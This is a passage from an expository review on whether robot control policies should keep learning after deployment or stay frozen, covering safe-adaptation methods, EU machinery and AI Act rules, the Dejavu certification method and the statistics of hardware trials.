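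The paper gives four reasons why the world keeps changing for such a system. Its own actions alter its surroundings, the surroundings also change for other reasons, people revise their goals, and new situations come up that no finite training could have covered. The paper acknowledges that some systems can stop learning because they have nothing left to learn, such as a program that has completely solved checkers.

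Two of its three case studies are commercial software. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and collects data for a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. Online learning raised the share of suggestions that users accepted by 28%. Lyft used online learning to match drivers with passengers and earned more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. These are strong results, but both systems get feedback automatically and their mistakes do little harm. For example, a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion. A robot may need repairs after trying a bad step.

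The paper's third case study, on the sim-to-real gap, describes no robot that kept learning in service. Its argument also doesn't distinguish mismatches present at deployment from those that develop later. If the simulator has the wrong mass for a robot's arm, that error doesn't change, so the robot could learn for ten minutes, as the Franka arm did, and then run a frozen policy. Only changes after deployment, such as wear or a new floor, give it a reason to keep learning.

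Wear is one such change, and *Position* illustrates it with a simulated pendulum that rusts. A controller had to swing the pendulum upright and keep it there as friction in the joint grew. One version kept learning, while copies saved every 30,000 steps ran without further updates. Across 30 runs, the saved copies got worse as the rust built up, while the learning version did not.

The experiment shows that a policy trained at one level of friction can fail at another. But the saved copies had not been trained across a range of friction (domain randomisation) and had no memory from which to infer the friction and adapt, so the experiment did not test the methods designed for this problem. A robot's owner can also deal with wear by replacing the joint.

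Requiring a measurable reward excludes many robots. The paper itself points out that a robot vacuum cleaner may have extensive instruments around it in the factory but gets only sporadic feedback in a home. A humanoid that needs a motion-capture system to compute its reward has the same problem once it leaves the laboratory.

*Position* answers the objection that frozen policies are safer by arguing that they also become unsafe as conditions change, or else depend on people to intervene. This is a fair criticism of relying on an old test after the robot has worn. But it doesn't follow that the robot should experiment on its own, since it could instead stop work until someone has inspected it.

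### Limiting the risk while a robot adapts

If a robot does adapt in the field, engineers can restrict what it may try. Held and colleagues let an arm start with weak motors and earn its strength. They require that

chance of an unsafe event × torque limit ≤ allowed damage

Suppose the allowed damage is 1 on this scale. If half of all attempts involve an unsafe event, such as the arm getting too close to something, the torque limit is 2 newton metres. Once the rate falls to 5%, the limit can rise to 20 newton metres. After each batch of attempts, the method measures the rate, adds a margin for how much the next change might raise it, and sets a new limit.

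The rule assumes that damage grows in proportion to torque, and it limits only the average damage, so a single bad accident is still possible. It suits an arm on a table, which is harmless at low torque, but not a humanoid, which falls over if its legs are too weak.

*Protective Policy Transfer* (Yu, Liu and Turk, 2020) describes a method for walking robots that trains one policy to do the task and another to keep the robot upright. A third network estimates how safe the robot would be if it took one more step under the task policy and then switched to the protective one. The protective policy takes over when this estimate falls below a threshold, and the task policy returns when it rises above a higher one. With a single threshold, the robot would switch rapidly back and forth between the policies.

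In a new environment, the robot starts with only the protective policy. It lowers the first threshold a little after each trial until a trial is unsafe, then does the same with the second. The search therefore causes at most two unsafe trials, though the robot can still fall later.

In simulated tests with the A1, the method's average reward was 1,282, compared with 475 for a domain-randomised policy that didn't adapt. A less cautious search for the thresholds reached 1,616 but caused about ten failed trials. Yu and colleagues didn't test the method on hardware.

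A different approach is to prepare many policies in advance and let the robot choose. In *SafeAPT*, Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) had a Kuka arm hit an ice-hockey puck to a target on a table without letting it slide too close to the edge. They didn't tell the system how slippery the table was. They had already built a collection of policies in simulation that sent the puck to different places, selecting each policy by its worst result across several levels of friction.

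On the real table, two statistical models predict the reward and safety of every policy in the collection. They start from the simulated results and improve after each shot. The robot may try a policy only if

predicted safety − κ × uncertainty ≥ safety limit

A larger κ (kappa) makes it more cautious. If the model's uncertainty is accurate, the chance of a violation is at most 2.3% per shot at κ = 2 and 0.13% at κ = 3. At κ = 2, the chance of at least one violation in 15 independent shots could still be as high as 29%.

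Kaushik and colleagues ran the real experiment eight times, with up to 15 shots each, and had no safety violations. A version that used the simulator's safety scores without updating them averaged 4.4 violations per run. The full method sometimes violated the safety limit in simulated tests, so the results on the real table are encouraging but don't guarantee safety.

The hockey robot picks a finished policy, and the protective method adjusts when to switch between two policies. Neither changes a network's weights in the field. This makes the possible behaviours easier to test beforehand, but the robot can't learn anything its designers left out.

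### Retraining centrally and shipping a new version

A manufacturer can also improve a policy without letting any robot learn by itself. Engineers use recordings from many robots to retrain the policy on a server, then test it and ship it as the next frozen version.

A fleet of 100 robots, each working eight hours a day at 50 steps a second, records 144 million steps a day. But the recordings all come from one policy doing its usual job, so they contain little information about what would have happened if the robots had acted differently. Training directly on such data can lead to the same overrated commands that caused the downward spiral.

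Engineers can instead use the recordings to correct the simulator, as Dao and Fern did with the Go2, and let the policy explore there. *QuadVerse* (2026) added a learned correction to a quadruped simulator, then kept the correction fixed while training an existing walking policy further. On the real robot, the updated policy followed commanded paths more closely in every type of movement tested, especially turns and figures of eight. It still turned better in one direction than the other, mainly because of a bias in the original policy. This was a single update in a research project, so it is stronger evidence for the training method than for running a fleet this way.

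*Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) also refined its policy in simulation, and notes that reinforcement learning on real robots often needs a lot of extra interaction. But the corrected simulator has to be good enough. Huang and colleagues point out that ASAP, a related method for humanoids, needs a lot of real data to cover varied movements, and that its learned corrections have no upper limit, which can lead to unwanted behaviour.

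When a controller is retrained centrally, engineers can easily compute the reward in simulation, check whether a new version has forgotten an old skill, and discard recordings from a faulty sensor before training begins. But any bad data they miss affects every robot at once. A company can limit the harm by sending the new version to a few robots first and keeping the old one ready.

The method is also slower to respond. A robot whose knee loosens may have to wait weeks for a new policy, and if that policy is a compromise for the whole fleet, it may not suit that knee. *Position* criticises periodic retraining because performance declines until people notice and step in, then jumps back up. It favours letting the system decide when to learn.

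Yet the paper's example, Cursor Tab, also works by collecting data from many users and releasing new versions, only much faster. For robots, the speed of this cycle depends largely on how long it takes to test each new version and, where required, get it approved again.

### Which senses of "not possible" survive?

An A1 quadruped learned to walk outdoors using its own sensors and a laptop, so it is physically possible for some robots to learn on hardware. Many robots outside laboratories may still be unable to do so because they have no way to measure their reward.

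Whether learning takes too long depends on the task. For one narrow skill with a clear reward and someone to reset the scene, 10 to 60 minutes of training on the robot can be enough. For a policy that has to handle many loads, floors and faults, training in simulation still takes far less time, and no experiment described here produced such a policy by training on hardware alone.

Danger is still a good reason not to let a full-sized humanoid learn by trial and error near people. The small humanoid learned on ropes, and the T1 had operators ready to stop it and a marked-off space to fall in. The methods that limit risk either suit robots that are safe when weak, have not been tested on legged hardware, or still allow some failures. Danger is a much weaker reason not to train an arm behind a fence or a small quadruped on foam mats.

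A ban on changing the controller's weights applies regardless of training results, but the people who imposed it can still approve a centrally trained replacement. They might also approve a set of frozen policies in advance, along with the rule for choosing among them.

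## Why test a frozen controller before training it further?

A team that plans to keep training its controller on the robot still has three reasons to test it frozen first, even though the weights will soon change. First, even a controller that will learn for years starts its first run with no experience of the robot. Second, a safety check covers only the weights that engineers checked, so its result may not hold after an update. Third, a score collected during training depends on both how good the controller was to begin with and how fast it learned. Kirk and colleagues give the first two reasons in their defence of the zero-shot problem, and the third follows from the way teams compute such scores.

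### The first run is always zero-shot

Kirk and colleagues expect many successful deployments to start with training in simulation, even if learning continues afterwards. They argue that the policy must already be "reasonably good" when it is deployed, or it wouldn't be safe. Harrison and colleagues likewise aimed for the best possible performance on the first execution.

In this argument, good performance and safety are nearly the same thing, but a robot can have one without the other. Smith and colleagues' A1 quadruped had no skill when they first switched it on, yet it could do little harm on foam mats. A humanoid that hardly ever falls may still be too dangerous for a crowded corridor. The first run requires an acceptable risk of harm in the place where it happens, so the argument is strong for a full-sized humanoid near people but weak for a small robot in a padded pen.

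A hardware test also involves a first run, but engineers can choose where it takes place and provide a harness, a soft floor and someone at the stop switch. If the policy keeps learning during the session, the version that later runs without the harness will differ from the one the engineers watched.

### A check covers one set of weights

In high-stakes uses, people will probably verify a policy mathematically or audit it with tools that help explain its decisions. Kirk and colleagues expect this to be expensive and to need repeating after each update. A single policy that works well without updates would avoid the repeated checks.

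Further training means repeating the tests, because all of a network's skills share the same weights, and an update that improves turning on carpet can also change how the robot responds to a shove on tiles. Even a small change in the weights can change behaviour a lot, since slightly different commands can leave the robot in a very different position after a few hundred steps.

If a full check takes three days and the robot receives new weights every night, the robot will always be running a version that nobody has finished checking. With four releases a year, the same check takes 12 days a year and covers every version before the robot runs it. This is a reason to freeze each version long enough to test it, not to freeze the policy forever.

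Some updates need less checking than others. Hu and colleagues adjusted only a short list of numbers fed to their humanoid's walking policy. The possible behaviours were already in the network, so a team could test a range of those numbers in advance. A team can't do this for an update that changes every weight.

Kirk and colleagues' survey excludes methods that relax the zero-shot restriction, but they write that relaxing it "will likely be possible" in real use. Engineers might collect data from the new setting, give the policy a description of it, or let the policy train there. Kirk and colleagues still consider the strict zero-shot problem worth solving, because engineers can add these methods to a policy that already transfers well.

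### What EU machinery law allows

Product law also ties approval to what the manufacturer assessed, but it doesn't ban learning outright. The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements for machines sold or put into service there, including industrial robots. It replaces a 2006 directive, and lawmakers delayed its application to give companies time to prepare.

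Under the regulation, the manufacturer has to set the limits of a machine's safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the operators nor the machine may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this explicitly includes changes during a learning phase. A robot arm would therefore be allowed to learn a quicker way to stack boxes, but not to ignore the speed limit that applies when a person is close.

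The European Union adds three duties for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. It must record data on its software's safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time. The limit on movement space matters most for learning by trial and error, because random exploration would have to stay within it.

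New weights don't automatically require a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that a machine meets the requirements. That duty arises only after a "substantial modification", which has to meet several conditions at once:

- the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan the change;
- the change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk;
- the machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

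A planned monthly update fails the first condition, so it isn't a substantial modification. But according to the EU regulation's recitals, the manufacturer should cover foreseen software updates in the original risk assessment, along with the risks from any intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. This is looser than the arrangement Kirk and colleagues describe, because a manufacturer can assess a planned series of updates in advance instead of repeating the full assessment after each one. That leaves open how to assess a neural network that doesn't exist yet.

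It is also unclear whether a frozen policy counts as "self-evolving". This matters because the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires third-party assessment for six categories, including safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation gives no technical definition of "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that learn after deployment, or also the far more common systems whose parameters changed during training and then stayed fixed.

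The European Union exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" from outside assessment, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers a frozen network. Its fixed weights fit that description. However, the exemption also refers to software "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and nobody programmed the network's behaviour line by line. The stated reasons for outside assessment include dependence on data and opacity, which apply to a frozen network as much as to one that is still learning. Until the authorities settle the matter, a cautious manufacturer would plan for an outside assessment.

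The rule applies only to safety functions, which are meant to remove or reduce a risk. A policy that walks a robot across a room probably isn't a safety function, but a learned monitor that detects danger and stops the robot probably is. Sun and colleagues' stoppability monitor could therefore fall under the rule if it triggered stops by itself instead of alerting an operator.

The regulation exempts machines specially built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A university could let such a robot learn without meeting these requirements, but a commercial humanoid bought for the same laboratory doesn't obviously qualify for the exemption.

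### The AI Act and changes planned in advance

The EU's AI Act has a more explicit rule for systems that keep learning. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a change that may affect whether a high-risk system meets the requirements normally makes it a new system, which needs a new assessment. Changes from continued learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The binding version, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, also requires these changes to be part of the technical documentation.

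A gripper might learn from experience to adjust its force between 5 and 20 newtons. The provider can document that range and test the gripper across it, and any force it later learns within the range needs no new assessment. A policy that changes all its weights by trial and error is much harder to describe in advance. Its provider could instead document the learning procedure, such as which data the system learns from and which test each version must pass. Neither text makes clear whether specifying the procedure in advance counts as specifying the changes.

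Robot makers can no longer rely on this rule directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from most of the AI Act to avoid overlapping requirements. Only a few of the Act's articles still apply to high-risk AI in machines, and Article 43 isn't among them. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026 and describes the Machinery Regulation as the primary framework now for AI that performs safety functions in machines.

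The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amending text, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, lists the parts of the AI Act that these additions must reflect, and this list also omits Article 43. For a robot that keeps learning, the question will therefore probably depend on the Machinery Regulation's exemption for changes the manufacturer planned.

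### Aviation separates learned from learning systems

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed while in use, from *learning* AI, which continues to adapt. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's concern that learning systems may adapt in ways that harm their performance, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile". The FAA (2024) listed the distinction among its guiding principles in a presentation on the roadmap.

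By this definition, a frozen policy with a memory is learned AI, even though its behaviour still changes when the floor becomes slippery. The roadmap is a plan for developing safety methods and does not ban either kind.

The EU's 2026 amendments require the Commission to take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The amended articles in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* don't distinguish between systems that are frozen after training and systems that keep learning, so any such distinction has to come from more detailed rules or guidance.

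### Separating robustness from speed of learning

Suppose two policies each make 100 attempts at a task on the robot, with an update after every attempt. Policy A's chance of success rises steadily from 50% to 90%, while Policy B's stays at 70%. On average, each succeeds 70 times, so their training scores are the same.

| | Frozen test before training | Score during training | Frozen test after training |
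|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Policy B | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The frozen tests show a difference between A and B that isn't visible in the training score. B is better for a robot that has to work immediately or can't learn, while A is better if someone can supervise 100 attempts first.

A training score also doesn't describe any single policy. A's 70 successes came from 100 versions that each made one attempt, and the deployed version may not have made any of them. Exploration noise also lowers the score, so success may rise when a team removes the noise after training, even if the updates did nothing.

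A frozen score is also the baseline for judging whether training helped, although a single early measurement isn't enough. If a robot succeeds in 60% of attempts in the first week and 75% in the fourth, training may have caused the improvement, but so may a tightened knee joint or better lighting. The team can separate these by keeping a copy of the original weights and alternating tests of the old and new versions on the same day. If the old copy also scores 75%, training added nothing. If the old copy has dropped to 45% because the robot has worn, training added 30 points, not the apparent 15. The *Position* paper used saved copies in a similar way to measure how much continual learning helped against rust.

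Testers can also compare the frozen policy's score on the robot with its score in simulation. Kirk and colleagues give priority to performance under test conditions, but suggest using the gap between the scores to choose between policies that perform about equally well. They also see a use for the gap where reliable performance matters more than the highest expected performance. If one policy falls from 99% in simulation to 82% on the robot and another from 81% to 80%, a cautious team might choose the second for a new building because its results have so far been more predictable.

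### When a frozen score misleads

The example of policies A and B also shows a problem with relying only on the first frozen test, because a team that did so would reject A, which ends up 20 points better. This could happen on real hardware too, since the Franka arm used by As and colleagues needed only about ten minutes of practice to become reliable. If further training is allowed, the team needs a second frozen test after a fixed amount of practice. The first test still gives some idea of how much supervision the robot needs during that practice.

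Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that good zero-shot performance and good continual learning may conflict, and that the right balance depends on the problem. They don't explain how the conflict would arise, but one possibility is that a policy trained to be cautious in many simulated worlds keeps repeating the same safe movements, so it collects little data about better ones. If so, a team that trains only for the highest frozen score could get a policy that is hard to improve. This is a good reason not to make the frozen score the only target, but it doesn't make the measurement less useful.

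A test result also becomes less reliable as the robot wears. A year after the test, its gears may be looser and its feet smoother. Freezing the weights removes one source of change but not the others, so the robot still needs retesting after repairs and at regular intervals. A policy that keeps learning needs retesting for the same reasons, and also because its weights change.

### How Dejavu tests a new version

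Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, describe a way to keep replacing a frozen policy with better ones. Their method, Dejavu, tests each new candidate on recordings made by an older policy that is already known to be safe, before the candidate controls the real system. It works as follows:

1. The safe older policy does its normal work, and the system records its runs.
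2. Engineers train a candidate in a simulator, starting from the older policy, and then freeze it.
3. Dejavu uses the recordings to estimate how much harm the candidate would cause, and calculates a cautious upper limit for that estimate.
4. If the upper limit is below the permitted level, the candidate replaces the older policy. If not, the older policy collects more recordings, until the candidate passes or the test gives up on it.
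5. After a pass, the new policy starts making its own recordings, which Dejavu uses to test the next candidate. After a refusal, the next candidate reuses the existing recordings.

Harm is measured as a *cost*, such as 1 for every time step the robot spends in a forbidden area. A policy counts as safe if its average total cost per run, with later costs weighted less, is no higher than a chosen limit.

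The third step relies on *importance sampling*, which reweights the recordings to match the candidate's choices. Suppose a delivery robot can approach a doorway quickly or slowly. The older policy chooses the fast approach in 20% of runs, and the candidate would choose it in 40%. In 1,000 recorded runs there are 200 fast approaches, 20 of which end in a bump, and the slow ones never do. Each recording gets the weight

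weight = candidate's probability of the recorded action / older policy's probability of it

A fast run therefore counts 0.4/0.2 = 2 times and a slow one 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times. The 20 bumps count as 40, which gives the candidate an expected bump rate of 4%, compared with 2% for the older policy. This estimate was made without running the candidate on the robot.

In a longer run, Dejavu multiplies the ratios from all the steps so far. If the candidate is 1.1 times as likely as the older policy to choose each of 100 recorded actions, the weight grows to 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and one recording can outweigh thousands of others. In practice, ratios above and below 1 partly cancel. Tangri and Calliess also penalise candidates during training for departing from the older policy, and cap the weights.

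### Betting that the candidate is safe

To decide when there is enough evidence, Dejavu uses a calculation that works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the candidate's average cost is below the limit. After each recording, the capital changes to

new capital = old capital × (1 + λ(m − Y))

Here Y is the recording's weighted cost, scaled to between 0 and 1, m is the permitted average on the same scale, and λ (lambda) is the size of the bet, which the method sets before using the recording. If the candidate's true average cost is m or more, the bets lose money or break even on average. The capital then has at most an α (alpha) chance of ever reaching 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of approving an unsafe candidate. With α at 5%, the candidate passes once the capital reaches 20.

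Take m = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. Each recording without any cost multiplies the capital by 1.05, so the candidate passes after 62 of them in a row. A recording with the maximum cost multiplies the capital by 0.55, and it takes about a dozen clean ones to make up the loss. (Dejavu adjusts λ as it goes, so these figures only illustrate the principle.)

With a higher cap on the weights, the test needs more recordings. If the higher cap widens the range of possible weighted costs tenfold, m shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 on the new scale, and the same pass takes about 600 clean recordings. In general, a candidate needs more recordings the closer its cost is to the limit. When random variation between recordings is the main difficulty, halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of recordings needed.

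An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the number of recordings was fixed in advance. A team that kept checking the interval and stopped at the first pass would approve too many unsafe candidates. The betting calculation remains valid no matter when or how often the team checks.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unsafe candidate will eventually pass. If 20 unsafe candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed total risk among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of it, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on, and these fractions never add up to more than 1. Tangri and Calliess improve on this by carrying a test's share over to later tests whenever the candidate passes, so a long series of successful updates doesn't use up the total.

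In the experiments, the total was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the chance that the starting policy was unsafe. This guarantees, with at least 90% probability, that no deployed policy exceeds the cost limit, however many updates follow. A poor simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it tends to produce candidates that need more recordings to pass or never pass.

### What the guarantee assumes

Dejavu needs an initial policy that is safe by design or that engineers have verified as safe using its own runs on the real system. Every later approval depends on the frozen test of this first controller, so Dejavu doesn't replace that test.

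The guarantee also requires that nobody trains or chooses a candidate using the current policy's real recordings or test results. Dao and Fern corrected their simulator with recordings from the policy they wanted to improve, and training a candidate in a simulator corrected that way would violate this requirement.

Costs must have a known maximum, and the weights must never exceed their cap. If any weight does, the estimated cost may be too low, which is more dangerous than an estimate that is too high. The weights should average 1 at every step, so a lower average means that the cap has removed some of the weight.

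The mathematics also requires the older policy to have some chance of choosing any action the candidate might choose. If the older policy always slows down at a doorway, its recordings contain no information about what happens when a robot doesn't. But many teams remove random noise from their policies before deployment, and keeping it could be risky for a humanoid balancing on one foot.

Dejavu helps with the conflict between safety and improvement, but it doesn't solve the problem of results becoming outdated as the robot wears. Tangri and Calliess assume independent runs, a fixed range of starting conditions and unchanging physics, and they leave changing systems to future work. A team could discard old recordings as the robot ages, but the guarantee wouldn't formally cover the changes in its physics. Dejavu also doesn't measure how quickly a policy would learn on the robot, since the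 candidates learn in simulation.

"Safe" is also limited here to a guarantee about the average run. If each serious fall counts as 1, nothing else counts, later falls count as much as earlier ones and the limit is an average of 0.01 per run, a policy that has one serious fall per 100 runs still qualifies as safe. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on who is near the robot.

### Results on simulated benchmarks

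Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated benchmarks. A running robot had to go as fast as possible without exceeding 3.21 metres per second, a second robot had to reach targets while avoiding 16 hazard zones, and a character had to cross a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid without stepping on icy tiles. In each benchmark, one simulation stood in for the real system, and the candidates trained in a second simulation that was deliberately too optimistic. Each result covers 20 training runs.

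Dejavu met its guarantee on all three and earned more reward than the other safe methods. HCPI, an older method that also tests candidates on recordings before deployment, was safe but barely improved its policies. SPiDR, which trains cautiously in varied simulators and deploys without a test, was also safe, but it earned less reward than Dejavu and needed tuning for each benchmark. CPO, which learns directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the cost limit.

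The budget for the two robot benchmarks was 10 million steps in the target environment. At 50 steps a second, that is about 56 hours for one robot, or 33 minutes for a fleet of 100. The robots would spend those hours doing normal work under a policy already known to be safe, which would cost far less than the same hours of supervised trial and error. But the benchmarks have no worn gears, late sensor readings or falls that damage the machine. Tangri and Calliess name the amount of data as their method's main limitation. A physical humanoid with dozens of joints could need much more data, because small differences in each joint's commands compound in the weights at every step.

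## What can a test of a frozen controller prove?

All of Dejavu's approvals depend on a test of the frozen first controller. Such a test can establish a limit on how often one fixed controller fails in the tested conditions. It can't show that the controller never fails, and it provides little evidence about conditions unlike those tested.

### From the simulator to full trials

Engineers can catch many mistakes before the robot moves freely, so it makes sense to start with the easy, harmless tests. Before testing, the team has to freeze everything that affects the robot's behaviour: the weights, the code that orders and scales the joint commands, the gains of the low-level controller and the safety limits. If someone changes a gain halfway through, the earlier results apply to a different system.

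Testing begins in the training simulator, with settings that were not used to train or choose the policy. For *SO-101 Bench*, a set of tabletop tasks for a cheap 3D-printed arm, the developer used 39 simulated episodes to choose among saved versions of each policy and 916 others to score the chosen one. The developer also keeps 37 of the benchmark's 138 objects private so that nobody can train on them.

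Testing a policy in held-out settings can show whether it has overfitted to its training conditions. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid on simulated household tasks. The best one succeeded in 80% of attempts at tasks it had trained on but only 25% at new tasks in the same scenes. But the held-out settings come from the same simulator as the training settings, so these tests can't show how a policy handles physical effects that the simulator leaves out.

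A second simulator approximates contact and friction differently, so it is a good check on policies that exploit errors in the first. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) ran their drone policies in Gazebo, a simulator that the drone's manufacturer had set up to approximate the physical machine. Two early policies that had passed every check in the training simulator couldn't complete the course in Gazebo. Such a failure is not enough to tell which simulator is wrong, and a policy that passes in both may still depend on something that both leave out.

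The comparison is also hard to interpret if other things change along with the physics. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) reports that one policy for picking up objects succeeded in 97.65% of attempts in one simulator and in none of 68 in another. Kim calls this a gap between simulators, but the objects, table layouts and cameras also differed. A scripted controller completed all 68 tasks, so they were possible, but the policy may have failed to recognise what its camera showed.

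Next, the team can switch off the policy, send the robot commands recorded in the simulator, and compare its movement with the simulated one. This can reveal swapped joints, wrong units, unexpected delays and motors that are weaker than their models. On a real G1, the *Zero-HLM* team replayed 25 simulated movements for picking up a banana, and all of them succeeded. But the team had moved the objects by hand to match the simulated contacts, so the replay could not reveal small errors in position.

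A replay also lacks feedback, so a small error that the policy would have corrected can ruin it, and a control loop that would be unstable with the policy running can appear stable. Engineers can also do the reverse and feed recorded sensor readings from the robot to the policy while the motors are off. This immediately reveals a tilt sensor with its sign reversed, because the policy commands a lean in the wrong direction, but it doesn't show how the robot would respond to those commands.

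The policy first controls the robot at low speed, with the robot in a harness or behind a fence and someone at the stop switch. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an arm moving at a third of its normal speed hits with a ninth of the energy. These runs reveal gross instability and show whether the emergency stop works.

The restraints change the physics, though. A harness that carries part of a humanoid's weight can hide weak knees, and one that lifts its feet off the floor recreates the situation in which the Unitree H1 thrashed on its crane. Tests at low speed don't reveal the loss of motor torque at high speed or the drop in battery voltage during hard movements. If engineers cap the joint speeds outside the policy, the robot moves more slowly than the policy commands, a mismatch that may never have occurred in training. If the policy accepts speed commands, commanding a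 slow walk avoids this problem.

Only full trials, at normal speed and without support, directly measure how often the robot succeeds. For the real-arm trials in *SO-101 Bench*, the operator reproduced 45 simulated layouts by projecting the simulated objects' outlines into the overhead camera's view and placing the real objects to match. Four of the five systems ran in alternating blocks, so that gradual wear or drift would affect them all about equally. The fifth ran in a later session, so wear or drift could have biased its comparison with the other four. The operator also compared the camera view with a reference picture before every trial. Over 225 trials, the camera moved by at most 2.6 pixels and the brightness changed by at most 7%.

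The testers also have to decide in advance when a trial ends and what counts as success. Most trials in that benchmark ended after 30 seconds, the object had to stay in place for 5 seconds, and pushing a neighbouring object more than an inch usually counted as a failure. The rules should also cover emergency stops. If a robot succeeds in 17 of 20 trials and the team discards the three failures as hardware faults, the result becomes 17 out of 17.

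### How many trials are enough?

If every trial has the same chance p of success and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the lowest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run 5% of the time:

p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

A perfect score in 20 trials supports only the claim that the success rate is above 86%. A robot that fails one time in eight would still get a perfect score about 7% of the time.

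When some trials fail, an exact calculation gives the range of success rates that fit the result. The soft-armed robot Baloo lifted its box in 22 of 25 trials, or 88%. The exact 95% interval for its success rate is about 69% to 97.5%, so its true failure rate could be anywhere from about one in forty to almost one in three.

Rare failures take far more trials. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a team needs enough trials that a robot with a 1% failure rate would probably have failed at least once:

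0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n = 299

All 299 trials have to succeed. If one fails, the team needs 473 trials in total to support the same claim. At five minutes each, 299 trials take 25 hours. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a thousand takes 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 250 hours.

Comparing two policies is also expensive. If their true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of trials per policy is roughly

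n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of finding a difference where none exists at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real one at 80% (80% power). It takes about 290 trials per policy to distinguish success rates of 80% and 70%, and about 80 to distinguish 80% and 60%. Even 80 trials is more than most published hardware tests include.

Running both policies on the same layouts can reduce the number of trials needed to compare them, because an easy layout then helps both equally. The best system in *SO-101 Bench* was an agent, a large language model that writes control code and leaves the grasping to a learned policy called Galaxea 0.5. On the real arm, the agent succeeded in 29 of 45 trials, and Galaxea 0.5 alone succeeded in 24. The agent solved 10 layouts that Galaxea 0.5 failed, and failed 5 that Galaxea 0.5 solved. If the two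 were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 30% of the time, so these trials don't establish that the agent is better on hardware.

A team that looks at the results before deciding when to stop testing can make a policy look better than it is. A policy with a true success rate of 70% has a 15% chance of succeeding in at least 9 of 10 trials. If the team runs three sessions of ten and reports the best, the chance of reporting at least 9 successes rises to 38%. Fixing the number of trials in advance prevents this, as does a betting calculation like Dejavu's.

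### Independent trials that resemble the field

All of these numbers assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a team runs 300 trials by making 30 attempts with each of 10 objects. Attempts with the same object tend to turn out alike, because an awkward handle is awkward every time. Even if the correlation between them is only 0.1, the trials carry as much information as

300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 77

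independent ones. Using 100 objects three times each would be much more informative, at 250 effective trials.

However many trials there are, they also have to resemble the robot's actual work. Suppose a delivery robot completes 299 trials on dry floors without a fall, but 5% of its deliveries cross wet floors, where it always falls. Its failure rate at work is at least 5%, five times the limit the test seemed to establish. The testers could include wet floors in the right proportion, or give a separate result for each kind of floor, but either way they need to know what the robot will encounter.

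### Can simulation replace the trials?

A team can run thousands of simulated trials overnight and estimate the controller's success rate in simulation very precisely. To estimate its success rate on hardware from those trials, the team also has to know how well simulated results predict real ones.

The usual measure is the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*. Testers run several policies in both settings and compute

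correlation = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

where sᵢ is policy i's success rate in simulation, rᵢ is its success rate on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all the policies. A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Kadian and colleagues used this measure for the navigation robots that slid along simulated walls.

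Simulated success rates can correlate perfectly with real ones and still be wrong. If three policies score 90%, 80% and 70% in simulation and 50%, 40% and 30% on the robot, the correlation is exactly 1, although every simulated score is 40 points too high. The coefficient also means little when there are few policies. With two, it can only be 1 or −1 unless their scores tie. With three, if the scores are normally distributed, unrelated scores would give a correlation of 0.88 or more about one time in six.

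Another measure, the *mean maximum rank violation*, judges the simulator only on how it ranks the policies. For each policy, testers find the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it and take the largest gap in real success rate between that policy and any of them. They then average these gaps across all policies. A perfect ranking gives 0. If testers compare only two policies, with real success rates of 40% and 35%, and the simulator reverses them, the result is 0.05, which is small because the real success rates are close.

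### When simulation is too optimistic

*SO-101 Bench*, from October 2026, ran the same five systems unchanged in simulation and on the physical arm. They were the agent and four vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The four models were trained for these tasks only on simulated demonstrations, although their developers had first trained the underlying models on data from other robots.

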